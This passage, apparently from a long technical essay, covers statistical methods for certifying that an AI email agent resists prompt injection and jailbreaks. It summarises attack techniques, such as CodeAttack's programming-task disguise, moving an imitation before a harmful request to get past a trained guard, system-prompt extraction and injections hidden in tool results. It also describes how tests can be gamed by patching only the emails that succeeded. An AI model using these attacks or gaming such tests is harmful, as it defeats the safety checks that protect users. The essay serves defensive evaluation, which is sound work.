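The 3,000 clean trials show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of emails succeed in an equal mix of the 20 tested families. For a new family, they support only the 14% bound in the table. The failure rate per email from new families could also be as high as 14%, because the result is compatible with about one new family in seven working every time. Testing a million emails from each of the 20 families would greatly lower the 0.1% bound but leave the 14% bound unchanged. If even one of the 20 families gets through, the 14% bound rises to 22%.

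To claim that at most 1% of new attack families would succeed against a system, testers would need 299 families that all fail against it, far more than any list in current use contains. *Beyond AUROC* covers twelve families. The taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has 17 basic mechanisms for single-prompt jailbreaks. If a system resisted all 17, the upper bound on the share of new mechanisms that would succeed would still be 16%.

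The company could reach 59 families just by dividing its attacks more finely. Kanwat's main test panel has 52 families, which differ in features such as label style, language and the number of imitation tasks. If a guard resisted all 52, the formula would give a bound of 5.6%. But all 52 are variations on the same trick, and if they were counted as one family, the bound would be 95%. The company therefore has to define its families before the test, and readers should check that definition before they look at J.

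### Leaving out one family at a time

Holding out families will probably also weaken the agent, because a company that knows 30 families and holds out 20 can train on only ten. Leave-one-family-out testing avoids this. The team trains the defence once for each family, leaving that family out each time, and tests each version on the family it has not seen. Every family is then used for both training and testing.

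Nayan, Ji and colleagues tested their detector AdvGuard this way in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). AdvGuard looks for series of queries that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. They used four attack families, and each round had about 2,000 test cases, half of them attacks. AdvGuard detected every attack in three rounds and 99.90% in the fourth, an average of 99.98%, with no false alarms.

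That is near-perfect for these four families, but four clean families still leave an upper bound of 53% on the share of new families that get through. One of the four wasn't strictly clean, because detecting 99.90% of about 1,000 attacks means missing roughly one. If a single success counts as getting through, the bound rises to 75%. The rounds also share most of their training data, so they aren't fully independent. Each round tests a different model, and a company would deploy one trained on all four families, which none of the rounds tests. The method is useful for estimating how well a way of training handles new families, but it doesn't certify a particular system.

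A fixed split with few attack families has the same problem. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a defence on three kinds of harmful prompt and tested it on 2,115 prompts from nine attacks, six of which were not used in training. With 30 training examples, the defence raised the share of these prompts that the open model Llama 3.1 rejected from 87.47% to 99.57%. Even if it had stopped the six new attacks completely, the upper bound on the chance that a seventh would succeed would be 39%.

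### Known families are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the held-out families are random draws from all the families the agent will face, but a team can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet. The known families are the ones that worked on some earlier system and that someone published. Developers read the same papers, so a family that the team left out of the training data may still have influenced the design of a filter or the training of the underlying model.

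These effects bias the 14% figure in different directions. Most new attack ideas fail, so the published ones are probably stronger than the average new idea. But attackers drop the ideas that fail and keep using the ones that work against current defences. Those surviving ideas matter most for a safety claim, so 14% is more likely to be too low than too high.

This objection is a good reason not to treat the 14% as a forecast, but it doesn't justify claiming a lower failure rate than the formula allows. If 20 attack families with no failures support an upper bound of only 14%, even assuming the next family resembles them, a company can't use them to claim 1% for attacks that may be worse.

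Splitting by date, where the company freezes the agent and then tests it on attack families that appear afterwards, is somewhat closer to the real situation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Blind, Not Weak*. They tested a defence for models that read both text and images, which transcribes and decodes disguised requests before a guard checks them. Four of their eleven attacks came from published work that they added six weeks after finalising the wording of the defence's instructions. On those four, the defence had a significant effect in eight of ten combinations of guard and model. The company could also pay outsiders who have never seen the agent to invent new attack methods, counting each outsider as one trial.

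### Held-out sets that missed something

Zhang and colleagues had made their design decisions on 100 harmful requests, so they also repeated the entire experiment on 100 new ones with every setting unchanged. Of 32 comparisons between the old and new requests, two gave p-values below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is good evidence that they had not fitted the defence to the first 100 requests, though with so few requests they could have missed differences of several points.

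The repeat used new seeds but the same eleven attacks, so it provides little evidence about new attack families. The study's results depended heavily on one family, CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. With all eleven attacks included, decoding before the guard's check produced no statistically reliable reduction in successful attacks for any of the ten combinations. When CodeAttack was excluded, it produced a statistically reliable reduction for nine of the ten.

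Kanwat split the attacks by structure. Certain label styles, most languages, and attacks with three or more imitation tasks appeared only in the test set, along with half of the decoy sentences and half of the imitation questions. Kanwat then trained a guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. Before training, 75.0% of the held-out attacks got past the guard, and afterwards 0.8% to 1.6% did.

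But a held-out set tests only the differences its designers include, and this split did not hold out position. Every attack in the test placed the imitation after the harmful request, as did nearly all the training examples. A search program that could move the imitation and had access to the guard's scores got past the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests. In 34 of those, its best attack placed the imitation before the request. The 1% figure is therefore a fair result for imitations at the end of a text, but it is almost no evidence about imitations at the start.

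Kanwat is unusually open about two other weaknesses. Kanwat added the test with held-out decoys after a first round of test results. In that first round, 380 of the 500 harmless texts meant to reveal false alarms had also been available for training, and one of the trained guards raised no false alarms on them.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful designs. The benchmark takes 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, and sends them to eight models both unchanged and rewritten by jailbreak attacks. MLCommons implemented twelve attacks and reports results for eleven. Its team chose the settings for each attack using about 15 other requests, which do not appear in the final test. On average, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one.

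The rules also bar testing any model that helped to create the attacks, choose their settings or judge the responses. A model that helped to create an attack would probably look worse than its competitors, because the developers optimised the attack against it. This bias would make a safety certificate more cautious, but it makes a ranking unfair.

The check for overlap compared model names, so it missed Qwen2.5-7B, which was on the list of systems to test under a slightly different name. That model had already been used to generate prompts for one of the attacks and to compare attack settings. The team noticed only after the test and kept the results. The affected attack supplied about one eleventh of the responses, so removing it could lower the model's rate of unsafe responses under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10, or seven percentage points if R is 30%. The next version will compare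 the models themselves.

This benchmark is for comparing systems, and its results would be hard to use to certify a low failure rate. The team selected requests that at least two of twelve trial models had answered unsafely and that most had handled safely, and reviewers then picked the ones that were easiest to rewrite. The resulting rate describes those requests, not harmful requests in general. There are also only 24 seeds for each type of harm, so even a model that resisted all 24 would have an upper bound of 12% on its failure rate for that type. Maple and colleagues give the small number of seeds as one reason for not publishing each model's results by type of harm.

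### Keeping the attacks secret

Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Copies of the prompts spread across websites that later models learn from, and people add them to training datasets. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has trained on the test set. Of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, only two came with enough information about their training data for an audit, and the audit could find only exact copies.

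Finding a copy of a test attack in the training data doesn't show how much it helped. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu hid the instructions inside an agent's tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the cases whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the cases whose instructions were not. Training on complete BIPIA inputs seems to have helped PIGuard far more than training on the wording of these attacks.

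Testing a model on an outside provider's servers can also leak the test, because the provider receives the attacks. MLCommons limited its first full benchmark to models that it could run without this risk, which excluded the closed commercial models that many people use. If the email agent relies on a hosted model, the company needs an agreement that the provider will not keep or train on the test emails. The company also has to keep its own test logs out of the data for the next version.

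Secrecy makes a result harder to check. MLCommons withholds the rewritten prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks, so most readers can't tell whether the attacks are any good or whether the eleven attacks use eleven different ideas. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks work. The 264 original requests, however, come from a public practice set, so a developer who trained on that set would have seen all of them. MLCommons plans to use its private set in future versions.

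For the email agent, someone outside the development team could hold the attacks, run the frozen agent and tell the developers only how many attacks succeeded. If the agent fails, the developers will want to see the emails that worked because they can then fix it much faster. The company then has to replace those attacks before it can certify the repaired agent. At $20 per expert-written seed, 299 new seeds cost $5,980, and new families cost more because someone has to invent them.

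## Retesting, several claims and stopping early

Using new attacks after every failed test keeps the company from overfitting to old ones, but each retest is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the company patches and retests the email agent after each failure, for up to ten versions, with 299 new attacks each time. None of the patches helps, so every version still fails on 1% of attacks. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through its test without a failure, so, as when a team chooses among finished versions, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company would then publish a claim at 95% confidence, and the log of the final test would show no failures.

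### Dividing the permitted error among tests

The company can prevent this by applying the limit δ to all its tests together. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. If the company plans ten tests and sets the permitted error for each at 0.5% instead of 5%, the chance that any bad version passes is at most 5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. The zero-failure formula gives ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2, so each test needs 528 clean trials.

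| Planned tests | Confidence level of each test | Clean trials per test for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 368 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 528 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 597 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 757 |

The number of attacks needed per test grows slowly as tests are added, because it depends on the logarithm of δ, but the total is still large. Ten fresh sets of 528 contain 5,280 attacks, which cost $105,600 at $20 per expert-written seed. The union bound requires only three more attacks per test than an exact calculation for ten independent tests (528 instead of 525), and it also holds when the tests are related.

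Good agents are less likely to pass the longer test. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of completing 528 trials without a failure, compared with 74% for 299 trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to 740 and the chance of passing to 83%.

The company often doesn't know in advance how many versions there will be. It can then give the first test half of the 5%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test takes 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, and every later test takes about 69 more than the one before.

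The company has to decide how to divide the 5% permitted error among its tests before it runs the first one. If it has already failed three tests at 95% confidence, it has used up 15%, and stricter later tests can't bring the total back to 5%. A test counts toward the total if passing it would have led to a claim, even if the company failed it.

### Claims about several kinds of harm

The same arithmetic applies when the company tests one version for several claims. Suppose it sorts injection attacks into ten categories of harm, such as leaking mail or deleting files, and wants to claim a failure rate below 1% in each. If the true rate is exactly 1% in all ten and the company tests each category at 95% confidence, it has a 40% chance of making at least one false claim. If it instead requires 528 trials without a failure in each category, it can publish claims for the categories that pass,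 even if others fail, and the chance that any of those claims is false is at most 5%.

The company needs fewer trials if it issues a single certificate, and only when all ten categories pass. An agent that doesn't deserve the certificate misses the target in at least one category, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. The company therefore needs no correction, and 299 clean trials per category are enough.

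The all-or-nothing rule makes it harder for a good agent to pass, because it has ten chances to fail. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category completes all 2,990 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. With 773 trials per category and up to three failures allowed in each, the same agent passes all ten tests 92% of the time. The company has to announce the rule in advance, because a team that passes nine of the ten categories will want to publish only those nine results.

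### Reusing one set when developers learn only pass or fail

New attacks are expensive, but the company can sometimes avoid buying them. Suppose an outsider holds 528 attacks, tests each version on all of them, and tells the developers only whether it passed. If testing ends at the first pass or after ten versions, the same 528 attacks can be used for every version.

The proof holds fixed the developers' habits, their other data and any random choices they make. They build version 1 without seeing the held-out set. If it fails, they learn only that it failed, so version 2 doesn't depend on which attacks succeeded, and in principle somebody could have written it down beforehand. The same is true of version 3, which they build after two failures, and so on up to version 10.

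The list is therefore fixed before anyone opens the set, and the attacks are independent draws that influenced none of the versions on it. Each version with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 0.5% chance of passing. By the union bound, the chance that one or more of these versions passes is at most 5%. This bound holds for every combination of habits, data and random choices, so it also holds on average over them.

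Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, proposed the method for scientists who explore data and want to confirm one discovery. They compare it to having a scientist pretend that each hypothesis has failed, think of the next, and test the whole list at the end. The mathematics requires only that the list exists, so the result holds even though few people could simulate their own future work this way. Their theorem also covers people who continue after a pass. If the company stops at the second pass instead of the first, the theorem multiplies the permitted error per test by 10² instead of 10, so the set has to contain 757 attacks.

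Reporting only pass or fail doesn't help if the company forgets to divide δ among the tests. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who saw only pass or fail results. The developer proposed 50 modifications to a model that was already as good as possible, and tested each on the same 100 cases with a permitted error of 10%. The procedure approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the last test, it indicated that the model's AUC had improved by at least 2 points, when it had fallen by 2.5 points on average.

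Several members of that team work at the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US and needs a practical way to approve a long series of software updates. The developer's next version can depend on whether the last one passed or failed, so ten tests could involve 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different versions. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them takes 988 clean attacks for a 1% target, less than a fifth of the 5,280 needed for ten fresh sets. It also lets the developer continue after every pass.

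Equal division is still wasteful, because it reserves most of the budget for versions nobody will build. When a version passes, Feng, Pennello and colleagues reassign its share to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making any error at all. If the version deserved to pass, approving it was not an error, so its share is still unused. If it didn't, an error has already happened, and further errors don't affect the guarantee. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases and mostly helpful updates, equal division approved two updates on average, and reassignment raised this to 4.5. A method that also used the similarity between successive models approved 5. The best method approved 5.5. It requires the developer to write down in advance a procedure for updating the model, and uses the similarity between the actual updates and those the procedure would produce.

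### When developers see the attacks that worked

A bare "fail" is frustrating for a team that has to repair the agent. Telling the team more requires a larger attack set, and the same counting argument gives its size. Each additional yes-or-no answer can double the number of versions the developers might build, and halving the permitted error per version takes about 69 more clean attacks at a 1% target. If the outsider responds to each failed test by naming one method, out of eight, that got through, ten tests could involve about 153 million versions. The set would then need 2,174 attacks, which is still fewer than ten fresh sets would need.

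If the outsider reveals a successful email itself, and that email takes 1,000 bits to describe, the requirement grows by about 69,000 clean attacks. The guarantee can also fail completely. Suppose an agent with a 1% failure rate fails on five of the 528 attacks, and the developers block the exact text of those five emails. If nothing else changes and the agent behaves consistently, the new version is certain to pass the same test, although its failure rate on new emails is still practically 1%. A good patch might also stop a thousand similar attacks, but it would get the same result on the old set.

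Scores leak information too. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants guess hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that get more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but do no better than chance on new cases.

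Honest analysts can produce the same result by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which the data were pure noise, so no classifier could beat 50%. The analyst selected 500 of 10,000 variables, keeping only those whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout data. A classifier combining these variables scored over 63% on the holdout set.

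### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that gives developers test results without letting them overfit in this way. For the email agent, the developers would have an open set of development attacks, and only the algorithm would have access to the held-out set. When they submit a version, the algorithm compares its failure rates on the two sets. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added to it, the algorithm returns the rate on the development attacks, which the developers could have computed themselves. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate, also with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

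The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. Here the records are attacks, so the developers can't learn enough about particular attacks to tailor the agent to them. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true rate until the number of times the developers have overfitted the development set exceeds a budget. The held-out set has to grow with 1/τ², with the logarithm of the number of submissions and, when the budget is large, roughly with the square root of the budget. Developers can therefore submit a very large number of versions, provided that few of them do much better on the development attacks than on new ones.

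The method needs far too many attacks to certify a low failure rate. With the theorem's constants, it needs about 100 million attacks for ten submissions, a tolerance of one percentage point, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 held-out cases and a threshold of four percentage points. Those settings work for a classifier with 60% accuracy, but if an agent blocks every development attack and fails on 3% of new ones, the method would usually report a 0% failure rate, because the gap is below the threshold.

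### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler mechanism for leaderboards, called the Ladder. If a new submission beats the best score so far by at least a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. The random guesses in the leaderboard attack would almost never earn a new score.

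The proof again counts the possible sequences of answers. With a margin of one percentage point, an error rate can improve at most about a hundred times between 100% and zero, so even a long series of submissions can produce relatively few sequences. A union bound over them shows that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), for k submissions and n held-out cases. The cube root is the main drawback, because halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do better than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even if the entrants fix all their submissions in advance.

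Taken literally, their theorem would require tens of millions of attacks for ten versions of the email agent and an error of one percentage point. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the required number of cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. Three teams at the company that query the same set separately and share their answers would count as three accounts.

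The Ladder and Thresholdout need more than 528 attacks because they estimate a rate that could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and their guarantees have to cover rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. A pass-or-fail test only has to determine whether a bad agent could plausibly have produced so few failures. The company could use a score from either mechanism as rough guidance during development and keep a separate sealed set for the certificate.

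Reusing a held-out set often does less damage than it could in the worst case. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality competition, and scoring them with the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. The ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting. They suggest that competitors who check only whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. But developers who patch an agent against the particular emails that succeeded are much closer to the worst case than these competitors were.

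### Stopping when the numbers look good

Repeated looks at one growing test cause the same problem as repeated tests. Suppose the company computes the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial and stops as soon as it falls to 1%. It is then using whichever fixed plan fits the failures so far: 299 trials with none, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time therefore has several chances:

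| Company gives up after | Chance that an agent at 1% has passed |
|---|---|
| 299 trials | 5.0% |
| 473 trials | 7.6% |
| 628 trials | 9.3% |
| 773 trials | 10.7% |

A company that keeps retesting this agent until it passes is certain to certify it eventually. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

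The exact bound assumes a fixed number of trials, but when the company stops at a favourable moment, that number depends on luck. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an evaluator who wants to stop at any time needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each trial, and the stated probability is the probability that all of them contain the true value.

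*CELEUS* (2026) examines Cer-Eval, an earlier published method that repeatedly updates an interval and stops when it is narrow enough. Cer-Eval also regroups the test questions based on the results so far. In a synthetic test, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, when they should have missed it at most 5% of the time.

### Betting against the agent

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that allows testing to stop at any time. It can be thought of as the fortune of an observer who starts with $1 of play money and bets against the hypothesis that the agent's failure rate is 1% or more. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the observer, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false.

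For a target of 1%, the company might bet on an alternative of 0.1%. After each trial, it multiplies its money by the likelihood ratio for 0.1% against 1%:

- after a clean trial, by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.0091;
- after a failure, by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1. If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. In either case, no stopping rule can give the company an expected fortune above the $1 it started with. Its chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because with a higher chance it could stop at $20 and have an expected fortune above 0.05 × $20 = $1. This bound is known as Ville's inequality. It lets the company check its fortune after every trial, certify the agent as soon as the fortune reaches 1/δ = $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of certifying a bad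 agent.

With no failures, the money after n trials is 1.0091^n dollars, which reaches $20 at n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 331.03, so the test takes 332 trials. One failure cuts the money to a tenth, so the clean trials have to multiply it by 200 instead of 20. That takes 586 clean trials, or 587 trials including the failure.

| Failures | Trials to certify by betting | Trials in a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
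| 0 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 587 | 473 |
| 2 | 842 | 628 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 773 |

The fixed plans need fewer trials in every row, but the company has to pick one row in advance. With the bet, the company can start without choosing a row and continue after a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs about 445 trials on average to reach $20, and it will always get there if the budget lasts. The fixed plan with 473 trials passes the same agent 92% of the time.

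The choice of alternative affects whether and how fast good agents pass, but not the 5% guarantee. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% tends to lose money on a bet designed for 0.1%, and has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. With a bet designed for 0.5%, passing without a failure takes 595 trials, but this agent will eventually pass, after about 1,940 trials on average. The fixed plan for this agent used 1,941 trials and passed it 82% of the time. A company that doesn't know which rate to expect can put half its dollar on each alternative. It then reaches $20 after 387 clean trials, and agents at either rate eventually pass.

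The company can use the bet for several versions by dividing δ as before. With ten planned versions, each tested on fresh attacks, the money has to reach $200, which takes 586 clean trials instead of the 528 needed in a fixed-size test. Each version has to start again from $1, because if the developers patched the agent halfway through and kept the money, reaching $20 would show only that some version had a rate below 1%, not necessarily the latest.

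### Evaluating fewer cases

E-processes also work when the evaluator chooses what to score next, and Zhou and colleagues use them for audits that pick cases based on earlier results. *CELEUS* uses them to reduce the amount of scoring. It starts with a fixed pool of questions, has a small model predict where the tested model is wrong, and mostly scores the cases where that prediction seems least reliable. This uneven selection would bias the estimate, so *CELEUS* gives more weight to the scores of cases that were unlikely to be chosen.

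The experiments covered two text-classification datasets (SST-2 and AG News) and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The researchers used six pairs of a small and a large model, with 50 runs each, and stopped when the 95% interval was five percentage points wide.

| Test set | Cases in the pool | Scored by a standard e-process with random sampling | Scored by *CELEUS* | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
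| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The method saves on labels and judgements, which matters when people have to score the answers, but it still runs the large model on the whole pool. A version without the small model, which sampled at random from the remaining cases, already saved 37% to 46%.

It would not help the email company much, because an interval five points wide can't support a claim of 1%. *CELEUS* also widens its interval further to allow for the difference between the pool and the population it came from. With the error split used in the experiments, that allowance is 2.7 percentage points for a pool of 3,000 attacks, even if the company scores every one and finds no failures. The pool would need more than 21,910 attacks for the allowance alone to fall below 1%, whereas the exact bound falls below 1% after 299 trials with no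 failures.

Hsu and Shekhar compared several rules for selecting questions on synthetic test data, and choosing uniformly at random sometimes did best. A rule that rarely picks certain questions has to give them very large weights when it picks them, which forces the evaluator to bet cautiously. The email company has a program that writes new attacks for almost nothing, so it would do better to draw them at random and use the simple likelihood-ratio bet.

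## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

When the email company reports 299 trials without a failure, it means that its judge flagged none of them. Any judge, whether a person, a program or a language model, can make mistakes. The exact bound therefore applies to the rate of flagged trials, which can be higher or lower than the rate of successful attacks.

### From flagged trials to failures

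A judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a trial in which the attack succeeded. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a trial in which the attack did not succeed. If the agent's failure rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share s × p of all trials and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − p). The flagged rate, r, is the sum:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

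p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test was checked on only 32 uninfected people.

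*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly when s and f are close together, because it divides by their difference. It can also give impossible estimates, such as a failure rate of −0.6% when a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags nothing.

### Missed failures

Suppose the judge catches 80% of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm. It flags an agent with a failure rate of 1% in only 0.8% of trials, so this agent gets through 299 trials without a flag 9% of the time instead of 5%. To restore 95% confidence, the company puts s × p in place of p in the zero-failure formula:

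n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.01) = 372.97,

so it needs 373 clean trials. A judge that catches only half of the successful attacks raises the number to 598.

Vets have the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. The sample-size formulas for this in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for infections that the test misses. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* puts the whole expression for r into the binomial formula, so it also allows for false positives.

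### False alarms and a second review

False alarms can make the test hard to pass, even for a safe agent, though they don't endanger customers. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, an agent that never fails will get through 299 trials without a flag only 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹).

Many judges are much worse than that. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a method for jailbreaking models over long conversations, compares its judge with human labels. The judge flagged 104 of 122 violations and 15 of 157 harmless cases, so its sensitivity was 85% and its false-positive rate 9.6%. These errors hardly matter for *ATTCK-R* because it estimates a true success rate of about 70%. But the same judge would flag about 10% of trials for an agent with a failure rate of 1%, and eleven out of twelve flags would be false.

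Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags five of 1,000 trials. The company could subtract the expected false alarms or have people review every flagged trial.

| What the company does with the five flags | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Counts all five as failures | 1.31% |
| Subtracts a false-positive rate of 0.5% | 0.69% |
| Reviews them and confirms one | 0.59% |
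| Reviews them and confirms none | 0.37% |

Subtraction is risky because it assumes the false-positive rate is right for this agent. If the judge raises no false alarms on this agent's responses, all five flags are real failures and the company should report 1.31%. Reviewing the five flags avoids this assumption and takes little work.

The reviewers need criteria written before the test, because the company has an interest in dismissing flags. Mixing in some attacks known to have succeeded, without telling the reviewers, would show how often they dismiss real failures. These wrong dismissals also reduce the overall sensitivity. If the judge flags 80% of failures and the reviewers confirm 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is 76%, and a 1% target needs 393 clean trials instead of 373.

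### Bounding the sensitivity from a labelled sample

So far the sensitivity has been a known number, but the company has to estimate it by taking a sample of attacks that people have confirmed as successful and counting how many the judge flags. As with the estimate of ρ, a clean run can't supply this sample, so it has to come from other logs.

People must find these successes without the judge's help, because reviewing only flagged trials never reveals what the judge missed. Spot checks of unflagged trials are not much better. If the failure rate is 1% and the judge's sensitivity is 80%, only about one unflagged trial in 500 is a missed success, so a check of 100 has about an 18% chance of finding any.

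The Clopper-Pearson method then gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, L, by putting an upper bound on the share of successes that the judge misses. Let U be the upper bound on the rate of flagged trials, or of confirmed flags if people review them. False positives can only add flags, so p is at most r/s, and

p ≤ U / L

whenever both bounds are correct. Dividing δ between them, with 2.5% for each, gives 95% confidence in the result. The table shows how many clean trials a 1% target then needs.

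| Confirmed successes in the sample | Flagged by the judge | Lower bound on sensitivity | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 69% | 532 |
| 20 | 20 | 83% | 442 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% | 446 |
| 100 | 100 | 96% | 381 |

The split can be unequal. For the judge that caught 90 of 100, allowing 4% for the count and 1% for the sensitivity lowers the requirement from 446 to 397. The company has to choose the split in advance, and the labelled successes have to be independent rather than variants of a few seeds.

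Judges reported to have missed no successful attacks were often tested on small samples. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, people checked 100 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed no successful attacks and raised four false alarms. The reported agreement statistics imply that either 32 or 64 of the records were real successes, so the 95% lower confidence bound on the judge's sensitivity is 91% or 95%, respectively. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does not treat zero observed misses as perfect sensitivity. It used 48 labelled cases per group to correct a comparison between two groups, and the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

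Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the labelled sample to estimate both error rates and apply the full correction. When failures are rare, their method allocates most of the labels to safe responses, about twelve for each successful attack if the failure rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. A company that reviews every flagged response doesn't need to know the false-positive rate, so it can use all its labels on successful attacks.

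Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, examine when adding a large test scored by a judge to a small random sample labelled by people is better than using the small sample alone. In their main simulation, which has a target failure rate of 25%, a good judge helps a lot. But with a 1% target, a true rate of 0.5% and a judge sensitivity of 90%, their formula implies that the judge helps only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.22%. They acknowledge that their approximation is weak for rare failures and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds in that case. They also warn against choosing a judge on the same labelled sample that measures its errors, because the chosen judge will look better than it is.

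### How well judges do on attacked models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity properly requires labelling every response, including those that no judge flagged. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did this for one attack, GCG, in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They ran it on two Llama models with all 520 AdvBench requests, and one researcher labelled the 1,040 responses, finding 48 successes. They then scored the same responses with eight automated judges. The table covers four of these judges and treats the observed rates as the true rates.

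| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Clean trials needed for a 1% target | False flags expected in 299 safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 319 | 6 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 350 | 8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 532 | 2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 1,105 | 14 |

The HarmBench classifier has the fewest false alarms, but it missed 21 of the 48 successes. Of its 16 misses on Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. An average sensitivity can therefore hide a type of harm that the judge hardly ever catches, so a company that sets separate targets for different harms needs to measure the judge's sensitivity to each one.

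Some of these "errors" are disagreements about what counts as harm, and another annotator might have labeled the same responses differently. The measured attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. With a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

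*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and had people label 6,642 of the responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were right about 57% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the cutoff for calling a response harmful didn't help much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, ranked harmful responses above harmless ones between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

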